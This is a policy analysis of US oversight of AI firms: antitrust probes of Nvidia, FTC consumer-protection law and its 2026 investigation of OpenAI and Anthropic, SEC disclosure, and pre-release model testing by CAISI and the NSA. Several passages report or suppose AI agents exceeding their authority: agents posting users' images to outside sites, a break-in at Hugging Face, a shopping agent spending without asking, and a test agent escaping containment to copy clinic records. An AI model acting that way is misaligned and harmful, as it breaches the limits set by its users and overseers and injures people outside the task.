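The Groq inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. By August 2024 officials were looking into rivals' complaints that Nvidia abused its dominance in AI chips (Fortune, *The government is reportedly investigating Nvidia for anticompetitive practices*, 2024). A month later, King and Nylen reported in *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* (2024) that the department had moved from questionnaires to subpoenas, but Nvidia denied receiving one. Both accounts could be accurate if the department had sent a civil investigative demand instead of a subpoena.

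One concern is that Nvidia makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and must adapt and retest them to use another company's chips. This alone would not violate Section 2, since customers may have chosen CUDA because it works well. The department would have to show that Nvidia added obstacles to switching. It has examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides computing work among chips. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA is reportedly in the spotlight of the DoJ's AI antitrust probe*, the worry was that a customer leaving Nvidia would also have to replace that software. Nvidia completed the purchase, for a reported $700 million, at the end of 2024.

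According to The Star's *Nvidia gets subpoena from US DoJ, Bloomberg News reports* (2024), officials were also concerned that Nvidia penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could do this without changing its prices. If a cloud company bought some chips from AMD, Nvidia could delay the company's next order, and the company would lose customers to rivals with newer equipment.

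By October 2026 the department had a more specific version of this theory. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting by 鲍, described officials asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If so, the Groq license would have given Nvidia another product to sell by using its strength in AI chips, and the department could treat the deal and the sales practices as parts of one case.

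Nvidia has said that it wins on merit and that customers can choose what suits them. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, it kept $72.1 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue after the direct costs of its products, a gross margin of 75 percent. A margin that high could come from monopoly power or from a product well ahead of the alternatives. AMD has won multibillion-dollar business from several AI labs, which makes it harder to argue that customers have no alternative to Nvidia.

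Nvidia chose an ordinary acquisition for Hugging Face, so the department can investigate before the deal closes, which Nvidia expects in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that officials want to know whether Nvidia would control "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it against rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and keep supporting other companies' chips. The department could ask a court to make such a promise binding as a condition of the deal, an option it does not have with a license that took effect a year ago.

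The antitrust investigation was still open in November, one of three Justice Department matters that could affect Nvidia, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*.

### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

Nvidia and OpenAI, which the 2024 division placed under different agencies, have made a deal with each other. In September 2025 they announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion while OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The plan was only a letter of intent. In early 2026 it became a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

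Nvidia also supports OpenAI by guaranteeing some of its rent. The planned guarantee fell from $250 billion to under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). In August 2026, Nvidia signed contracts that cap the guarantee at $105 billion. They cover leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity at a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, which will be built in nine phases. If OpenAI's affiliate defaults, Nvidia pays defined parts of the rent and power bills. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

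In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. This term may affect competition more than the shares do, because it closes a very large site to AMD and other chip makers while it applies. But it covers only one site, and AMD still has a large customer in OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips.

The stake also raises the concern that Nvidia might favor OpenAI over other developers when it allocates chips. Nvidia's other holdings make this less likely, since it has also invested in Anthropic and would hurt that investment by denying the company chips. These holdings also give one supplier a financial interest in several competitors. Osmonbekov (2026) calculated in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months.

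Nvidia may not have had to report its $30 billion investment in OpenAI to the antitrust agencies, although the amount is more than 200 times the reporting threshold. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers only voting shares, and under the 2025 plan Nvidia was to receive non-voting ones. If the 2026 shares carry votes, Nvidia could still claim the exemption for passive investors with holdings of up to 10 percent. Its stake is probably around 4 percent. However, Nvidia builds its own AI models, and the agencies do not normally regard a competitor as a passive investor.

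Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC has announced a review of Nvidia's stake in OpenAI. The Justice Department seems more likely to review it because, according to Stan, its investigation covers Nvidia's holdings in other companies, though the reports do not single out OpenAI. The advocacy group Demand Progress instead asked the FTC to investigate the original $100 billion plan. The senators' letters of February and March 2026 were about license-and-hire deals. Congress would have to ask both agencies to find out who was responsible for overseeing the OpenAI investment.

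### Where the inquiries stand

| Inquiry | Agency | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI partnerships | FTC | Staff report in January 2025, no known case |
| Microsoft's deal with Inflection | FTC | No public result |
| Microsoft's cloud, software and AI business | FTC | Reported active in February 2026, no known case |
| Nvidia's sales practices and investments | Justice Department | Open, no case |
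| Nvidia's deal with Groq | Justice Department | No conclusion reported |
| Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | Justice Department | Questions under way before closing |
| Nvidia's stake in OpenAI | None announced | Possibly part of the wider Nvidia inquiry |

The lack of cases does not show that the companies obeyed the law or that the agencies are unwilling to sue. Agencies often close investigations without announcing it, and the FTC may have dropped the Inflection matter because it found no violation, doubted it could win, or had folded the matter into the wider Microsoft inquiry. The Justice Department told Reuters that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", which does not suggest that it plans to sue Nvidia, but it has kept the investigation going under two administrations.

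The 2024 division is also hard to blame. There is no public evidence that either agency held back an inquiry because of it, and monopoly cases are slow even when one agency has clear responsibility. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. If the department sued Nvidia in early 2027 and the case took as long, a remedy would come in late 2031, about three years after the first phase of the Ohio site is due to be ready.

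## Investigating harm to consumers and investors

The FTC can act against an AI company without defining a market or proving a monopoly. Besides unfair competition, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and in 2026 the agency began using this ban to investigate AI safety failures. The SEC enforces a similar ban on misleading statements, but it protects investors rather than consumers.

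### Deception

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Suppose a developer advertises that its shopping agent always asks before spending money, but its own tests show that the agent skips this step in one purchase out of 20. The FTC would have a good deception case, because the claim is false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and it would affect whether the customer gives the agent a card number. If the developer had warned customers that the agent sometimes spends without asking, the FTC would probably have no deception case, although the agent would be just as unreliable. A company that publishes detailed safety promises therefore gives the FTC more to enforce than a company that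 promises nothing.

### Unfairness

Unfairness does not depend on what the company said. Under a test that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The injury is usually financial or a risk to health or safety, and a small loss to each of many people can be enough.

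The closest precedents concern data security. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* points out that the FTC has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. In 2015 a federal appeals court let such a case against the hotel group Wyndham proceed, although no rule specified what security a hotel needed. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable security without specifying what LabMD had to do or stop doing. An order on containing AI agents would have to be more specific, so the FTC would need to know which containment measures work. Much of the government's expertise in containment is at CAISI and the NSA.

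An incident at OpenAI shows how the two tests differ. The company revealed in September 2026 that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). The images came from training data that included users' prompts. To test for deception, the FTC would compare what happened with what OpenAI had told users about their data. Under the unfairness test, OpenAI could argue that users could have avoided the injury because ChatGPT has a setting for opting out of training. The FTC could reply that nobody choosing that setting could have foreseen that an agent would publish the images.

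### From demand to penalty

The FTC's commissioners first authorize the staff to use compulsory powers. The agency can then send civil investigative demands to the company, its executives and anyone else likely to have relevant evidence. A recipient has at most 20 days to ask the commission to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

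If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. Most companies settle by signing a consent order, usually without admitting a violation. The FTC takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final, and the order typically lasts 20 years. A company that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge, then the commissioners, and then a federal appeals court. The FTC can also ask a federal district court directly for an injunction.

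An order can be expensive even without a fine. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial recognition models it had developed using its users' photos. For a frontier developer, having to delete or retrain a model could cost more than most penalties.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company also broke a specific rule or statute that carries penalties. Microsoft, for example, paid $20 million in 2023 to settle claims that it had violated the children's privacy rule by collecting children's data through Xbox. There is no comparable federal rule on containing AI agents.

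Getting money back for harmed consumers has also become harder. The FTC used to obtain refunds by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section authorizes injunctions, not refunds. The FTC can still seek compensation under Section 19. Unless the company broke a rule, the agency must first obtain a final order through its own proceedings. It must then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, a standard that a careless safety test would rarely meet.

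Once a company is under a final order, each violation can cost it up to $53,088. If OpenAI had already been under an order to keep users' images private when its agents posted them, the maximum penalty would have depended heavily on how a court counted the violations.

| Unit of violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each known posting | 53 | $2.8 million |
| Each day of a failure lasting a year | 365 | $19.4 million |
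| Each affected user, if there were 100,000 | 100,000 | $5.3 billion |

Courts can impose much less than the maximum. The figure in every row would be zero without an earlier order or a rule that carries penalties. An existing order can lead to a large penalty, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

### The inquiries of 2023 and 2025

The FTC first investigated OpenAI over consumer protection in 2023, when it sent the company a civil investigative demand about ChatGPT. *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, a note by the law firm FKKS, emphasizes the demand's focus on marketing. The FTC asked for the documents an agency needs for a deception case: all advertisements and public statements about the products' capabilities and accuracy, disclosures of their risks, and research on how well consumers understood them.

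The FTC's 2023 inquiry also covered possible damage to people's reputations. If ChatGPT's output attributes an invented crime to a real person, that person is harmed even if they have never used ChatGPT, so the FTC was already looking at harm to non-users. The agency is not known to have brought a case.

In September 2025 the FTC opened a study of companion chatbots, using the same Section 6(b) power as in its study of cloud partnerships. It ordered Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies to explain how their chatbots interact with children and teenagers (Swift and Miller, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*, 2025). The FTC asked about age restrictions, safety features, data sharing and how the companies make money from the chatbots. Parents were already suing some of the companies over their children's suicides (Axios,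 *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025).

The study lets the agency compare practices across several companies, which a demand to OpenAI alone could not do.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The agency is examining whether the companies broke the FTC Act. According to Deutscher, a source told The New York Times that the investigation included unfair or deceptive practices and "probably" harm to consumers from rogue agents.

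The FTC sent the first demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The marketing and privacy documents would mostly help with a deception case, while the records of incidents and safeguards would mostly help with an unfairness case. Because the FTC asked for both, it can choose between the two theories later.

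*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Anthropic was pitching its planned stock market listing to investors the same day. Curi wrote that the demand appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence for this is thin, since an FTC spokesperson said the agency had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, which the spokesperson did not name. By early December, the FTC was not known to have filed a complaint against any of the companies.

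The nonprofit evaluator METR helped OpenAI investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic later hired it to review incidents involving Anthropic's own agents. Capelouto and Gold listed METR among the subjects of the FTC's investigation, but METR does not sell a frontier model to consumers, and the FTC can send demands to witnesses as well as suspects. METR's records could show what the companies knew and when. However, developers may share less with an outside evaluator if they expect the FTC to obtain its files.

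Accounts of when the investigation began differ. A senior FTC official told the New York Post that Ferguson had opened it "a few weeks ago" but also that it predated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, at least two months before the FTC confirmed the investigation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) dated the start to "this summer", and Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cited the Post as saying that it had been underway for months. An official told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the break-in, which then made the matter more urgent. The formal investigation may have begun some time after those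 first concerns. If it did begin before the break-in, it must have started with a different suspicion, which the FTC has not described.

Ferguson has been skeptical of the companies' motives. Speaking at Georgetown University on September 15, he said that companies asking for regulation were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The week before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. He has also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

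These views are compatible with the investigation, since Ferguson wants the government to look to existing law before it writes new law. He has suggested that developers should be liable when cybersecurity tests in which they instruct agents end in hacks. But whether a company wants protection from competitors has no bearing on whether it deceived or unfairly injured consumers. If the FTC sues Anthropic, the company could cite Ferguson's remarks as evidence that he had prejudged the case.

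| Inquiry | Legal tool | Main subject | Known recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Civil investigative demand | ChatGPT's accuracy, marketing and data protection | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Section 6(b) orders | Companion chatbots and children | Seven companies |
| 2026 | Civil investigative demands | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | OpenAI, Anthropic and unnamed individuals |

### When the injured person is not a customer

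Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes the test environment and copies records from a small clinic's computers. The clinic's 2,000 patients each spend $100 protecting themselves against identity theft, or $200,000 in total. Neither the clinic nor the patients have used the developer's products. A deception case would be difficult because the developer never told them anything.

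Unfairness fits better because the law protects "consumers", and courts have not required them to be the defendant's customers. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC case against Accusearch, a website that sold people's telephone records without their consent. In 2010 another court ruled against Neovi, whose software let fraudsters print checks on strangers' bank accounts. Neovi had argued that its users caused the harm. This defense would be weaker for the AI developer, since it was running the agent itself.

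The patients' loss is probably substantial, and they could not have avoided an attack by a system they knew nothing about. Weighing the injury against the benefits is harder, because the result depends on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is testing agents for hacking skills, the developer can point to all the vulnerabilities that such tests help people fix. But if the practice is instead running the test without adequate isolation, the relevant benefit is the money the developer saved. The FTC should then win on this point if, for example, better isolation would have cost $50,000 and would probably have prevented the $200,000 injury.

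The test works less well as the facts move away from ordinary consumer harm. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, so the clinic might qualify, but the case is weaker for a large technology company or a foreign government agency. The developer could also argue that one accident is not a "practice", although the FTC could answer that the weak isolation was the practice and that it existed before the accident.

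Rare but catastrophic risks are even harder to address under the FTC's unfairness test. In the LabMD case, the FTC argued that a practice could be "likely" to cause injury even when the probability was low, if the possible injury was large enough. The appeals court doubted this reading when it put the FTC's order on hold in 2016, and it did not settle the question in its final decision. If "likely" means probable, the test does not cover a developer taking a 1 percent risk of a disaster until the disaster happens.

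The FTC would also have more trouble pursuing a developer if a customer misused the model. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving users the means to produce fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and under his leadership the FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025. The current commission therefore seems more likely to pursue a developer whose own test went wrong than one whose customer used a general-purpose tool to hurt someone.

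Victims cannot enforce Section 5 themselves, so private plaintiffs have to rely on other laws. One public interest law group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging an unfair business practice.

### What companies must tell investors

The SEC can also investigate the same events when a company misleads its investors. On the same day in July 2019, Facebook settled FTC and SEC cases that both involved Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in the FTC case for breaking promises about users' privacy, and $100 million in the SEC case for telling investors that someone might misuse the data when it already knew that someone had.

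Microsoft and Nvidia are publicly traded, so they must file regular reports on their finances and main risks. Companies may not make false statements about material facts, or leave out material facts if the omission makes their other statements misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements, although other SEC rules require some disclosures.

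In 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty for not telling investors how much cryptocurrency mining was contributing to the growth of its gaming business. The SEC objected because investors could not judge how reliable that growth was, not because Nvidia sold chips to miners.

Anthropic came under stricter rules when it filed in 2026 to list its shares. If a registration statement contains a material error or omits a required fact, people who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them, so Anthropic has a strong reason to be frank. It warned in its filing that the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi reported. In its prospectus, it also called the legal risks of AI agents significant and unpredictable, according to Milwaukee Sun. Investors and the public can therefore learn about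 dangers that the FTC might keep confidential during its investigation.

OpenAI does not have to file regular public reports while it remains private. It still cannot legally deceive people who buy its shares in private sales, and in 2024 the SEC was reportedly examining whether the company had misled investors.

Disclosure rules can also leave out incidents that matter to the public. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. If a listed developer's agent broke into another company's computers without harming the developer's own systems, the developer might have nothing to report under this rule. The victim might have to report the incident, but only if it was also listed and the damage was material to its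 investors.

Disclosure law measures harm by its importance to investors, so it does not set safety standards. If an AI system made by a company of Nvidia's size caused $50 million of damage to strangers, the amount would be about 0.05 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Investors might reasonably ignore that damage, however serious it was for the people harmed, unless it threatened the company's reputation or future sales.

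A company can also comply with disclosure rules by describing a danger accurately, without reducing it. SEC staff review a registration statement for completeness and clarity, but they do not decide whether the business is safe or whether its shares are a good investment. If Anthropic told investors that its next model might attack other companies' computers, the SEC could ask for more detail, but it could not require Anthropic to fix the model.

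## Testing models before release

Testing a model before release lets officials look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still change or delay it, whereas lawsuits and disclosure rules mostly deal with harm after it has happened. CAISI and its predecessor have done this testing since 2024, and Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a role in June 2026.

### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's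 o1 for skills in biology, hacking and software development.

Commerce renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. On May 5, 2026, the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) reports that the department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. By the time of the May announcement, the office had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Meta, which also builds frontier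 models, was not among the five companies with agreements.

The tests can improve a product quickly when the developer cooperates. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If it had refused, CAISI could have done little more than warn other agencies, because it has no power to demand a model, order a repair or block a release.

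The office is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article calls the office "tiny" but gives no head count. The $20 million in the bill that Transformer discussed would raise its budget to about a quarter of its counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

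Control of the office has also been moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that around April Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials, National Cyber Director Cairncross and Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men.

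### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

| Task | Responsible | Must consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, NIST | August 1, 2026 |
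| Designate a covered frontier model | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the Defense Department as appropriate | No deadline |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST | August 1, 2026 |
| Form a cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | July 2, 2026 |

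NIST, CAISI's parent agency, helps design the benchmark, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about any particular model. NIST's role was a late addition. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the corresponding part of an earlier draft did not mention NIST's director.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft asked for 90) and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The partners are supposed to use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

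Under the order, the government's 30 days of access come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". Defense One and other outlets instead described the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or say how long the partners' early access may last. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

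The Treasury-led clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the response when such models find software flaws. If a model discovers a flaw in software that hospitals use, several companies and agencies may be scanning for the same flaw, and someone has to confirm it and get a patch to the hospitals in time. Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the White House launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defense, The Next Web reported.

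Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can still restrict releases under other laws, because section 5, in the text published in the Federal Register, preserves every power they already have by law. Those powers include export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer that disagrees with a designation therefore has no appeal under the order, although it could still challenge an agency's action under another law.

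### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer with a CAISI agreement finishes training a model on January 4, 2027, and takes every voluntary step.

| Date | Step | What determines the date |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The developer finishes training | The developer |
| January 11 | It gives CAISI access and asks whether the model is covered | The developer |
| January 25 | The NSA director designates the model | The NSA; the order sets no deadline |
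| February 1 | Government access under the order begins | The developer and the government |
| March 3 | Access ends and trusted partners receive the model | The 30-day limit |
| March 17 | The public receives the model | The developer, perhaps at the government's request |

The process takes 72 days, but the order limits only 30 of them. If the NSA director needed four more weeks to decide on the designation, every later date would move back four weeks and the government would still comply with the order. The two weeks between the partners' access and the public release are also an assumption, which roughly matches what happened with GPT-5.6.

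The order gives the testers no power to extend the review if they still have doubts on March 3. The developer could release the model, but would have to consider what else the government might do. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that developers be free to release a model when the time runs out unless officials name a legal power to restrict it and give their reasons. This would protect the developer from an open-ended request. It would also put pressure on the testers, since a review that ran out of time would have the same result as one that found nothing.

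Officials reportedly asked companies in August to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late helps ensure that the results apply to the version people will use, since further training can change what a model does, but it leaves little time for repairs. If testers found a serious problem on February 25, the partners' release would be six days away, and the earlier results might no longer apply once the developer retrained the model to fix the problem.

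### The framework nobody outside may read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline. The next day its staff went over it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so almost everything the public knows about it comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed.

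According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses the models.

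Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interpreted the last point as referring to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a new model for up to a month, a restriction the order does not mention. The limit could instead apply to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access. The published order does not make clear which reading is correct, and the difference matters a great deal to a developer that uses its newest model to write its own code.

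Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts these models after release. This means less paperwork for American developers of open models, though some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. OpenAI can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous use after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models.

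The exemption matters less for Chinese models because their developers were unlikely to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", a lobbyist told Axios, referring to two advanced Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). American officials can test those models only after release. In August, officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

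The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A week earlier, Hale (2026) covered criticism from the group Protect Democracy and a lawsuit over the secrecy in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

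Secrecy may also reduce participation. People familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that companies that officials have not briefed might stay out of the framework because they know too little about it. This is a particular problem for a voluntary scheme, because these are also the developers the government knows least about.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

A week after President Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connected the pause to a fight inside the White House over who would review models and how much the public would see. Testing continued, but in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News wrote that CAISI had stopped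 publishing its research.

That description is too broad, because NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on June 16, after the reported pause. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of models' chemistry risks made through a partnership with the office, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November the office asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

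The pause therefore seems to affect mainly the results for American companies' models. Outsiders can still learn something about how the office measures danger and how a Chinese model performed, but they have little way of knowing whether the newest American models were tested or whether they passed. The developers publish their own results, but without CAISI's reports, outsiders have no government findings to compare them with.

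### A standards office or an intelligence agency

The NSA has an advantage in testing models because it knows what attackers can already do. Suppose a model can break into a widely used type of router. Releasing it would mostly help less skilled criminals if foreign intelligence services have had the same technique for years, but would help everyone, including those services, if nobody has it yet. A civilian tester without access to classified intelligence may be unable to tell which is true. The NSA also employs people who attack and defend networks professionally, and it can handle an unreleased model in secure facilities.

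Some of the testing has to stay secret, no matter who does it. If the test tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and attackers could study the methods. Even Tillipman, who criticizes the order's design, considers confidential tests defensible.

De Mooy objects that the standard itself is now secret, as well as the test questions. She argues that export controls show the government can separate the two. For decades officials have published technical limits, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government's own methods of assessment stayed classified. A published threshold for AI could, for example, cover any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, while the tasks that measure this remain secret.

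An intelligence agency is also poorly placed to hear complaints. Under the order, the NSA helps set the standard and its director applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake. The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a standards office does not. It gathers intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw found by a model stay unfixed. Developers with foreign customers have reason to worry about how this looks to those customers.

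Public trust matters most in the choice of trusted partners. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with early access and found no published criteria for joining them. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving one political party's committee an advanced model before an election while refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to find out under secret rules. The criticism extends beyond the administration's opponents. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the White House had put testing in a "black box". Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to create a civilian framework, told reporters that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

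CAISI's recent history weakens the case for giving the work to a civilian office. CAISI stopped publishing some of its results because officials told it to, and its staff have been informally reporting to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that political appointees could change or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and money. Civilian control does not guarantee openness unless the law also protects the office's budget and its right to publish.

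Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the standards, accredited outside assessors run many of the tests, and the NSA supply the classified threat information in a confidential annex. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would test. An extra assessor would take up part of a 30-day review, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

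This division seems better than giving either office the whole job. The NSA knows things that CAISI cannot learn alone, but it can share them without controlling the designation. CAISI would need far more than $10 million a year to run such a system, and developers could still refuse testing unless Congress made it compulsory.

### Where two testers can fail

CAISI and the NSA both test models' hacking skills. In the example above, CAISI would start on January 11 and the NSA on February 1, perhaps with similar tasks. The developer would have to answer many of the same questions twice. More people would also have access to the unreleased model, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

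A second test can catch an error in the first, but the testers have to compare their methods to find out why their results differ. If CAISI found little danger and the NSA designated the model anyway, CAISI's staff would need clearance to see the classified benchmark before they could examine the reason. The developer might never learn the reason, because the order lets officials share assessments "as appropriate".

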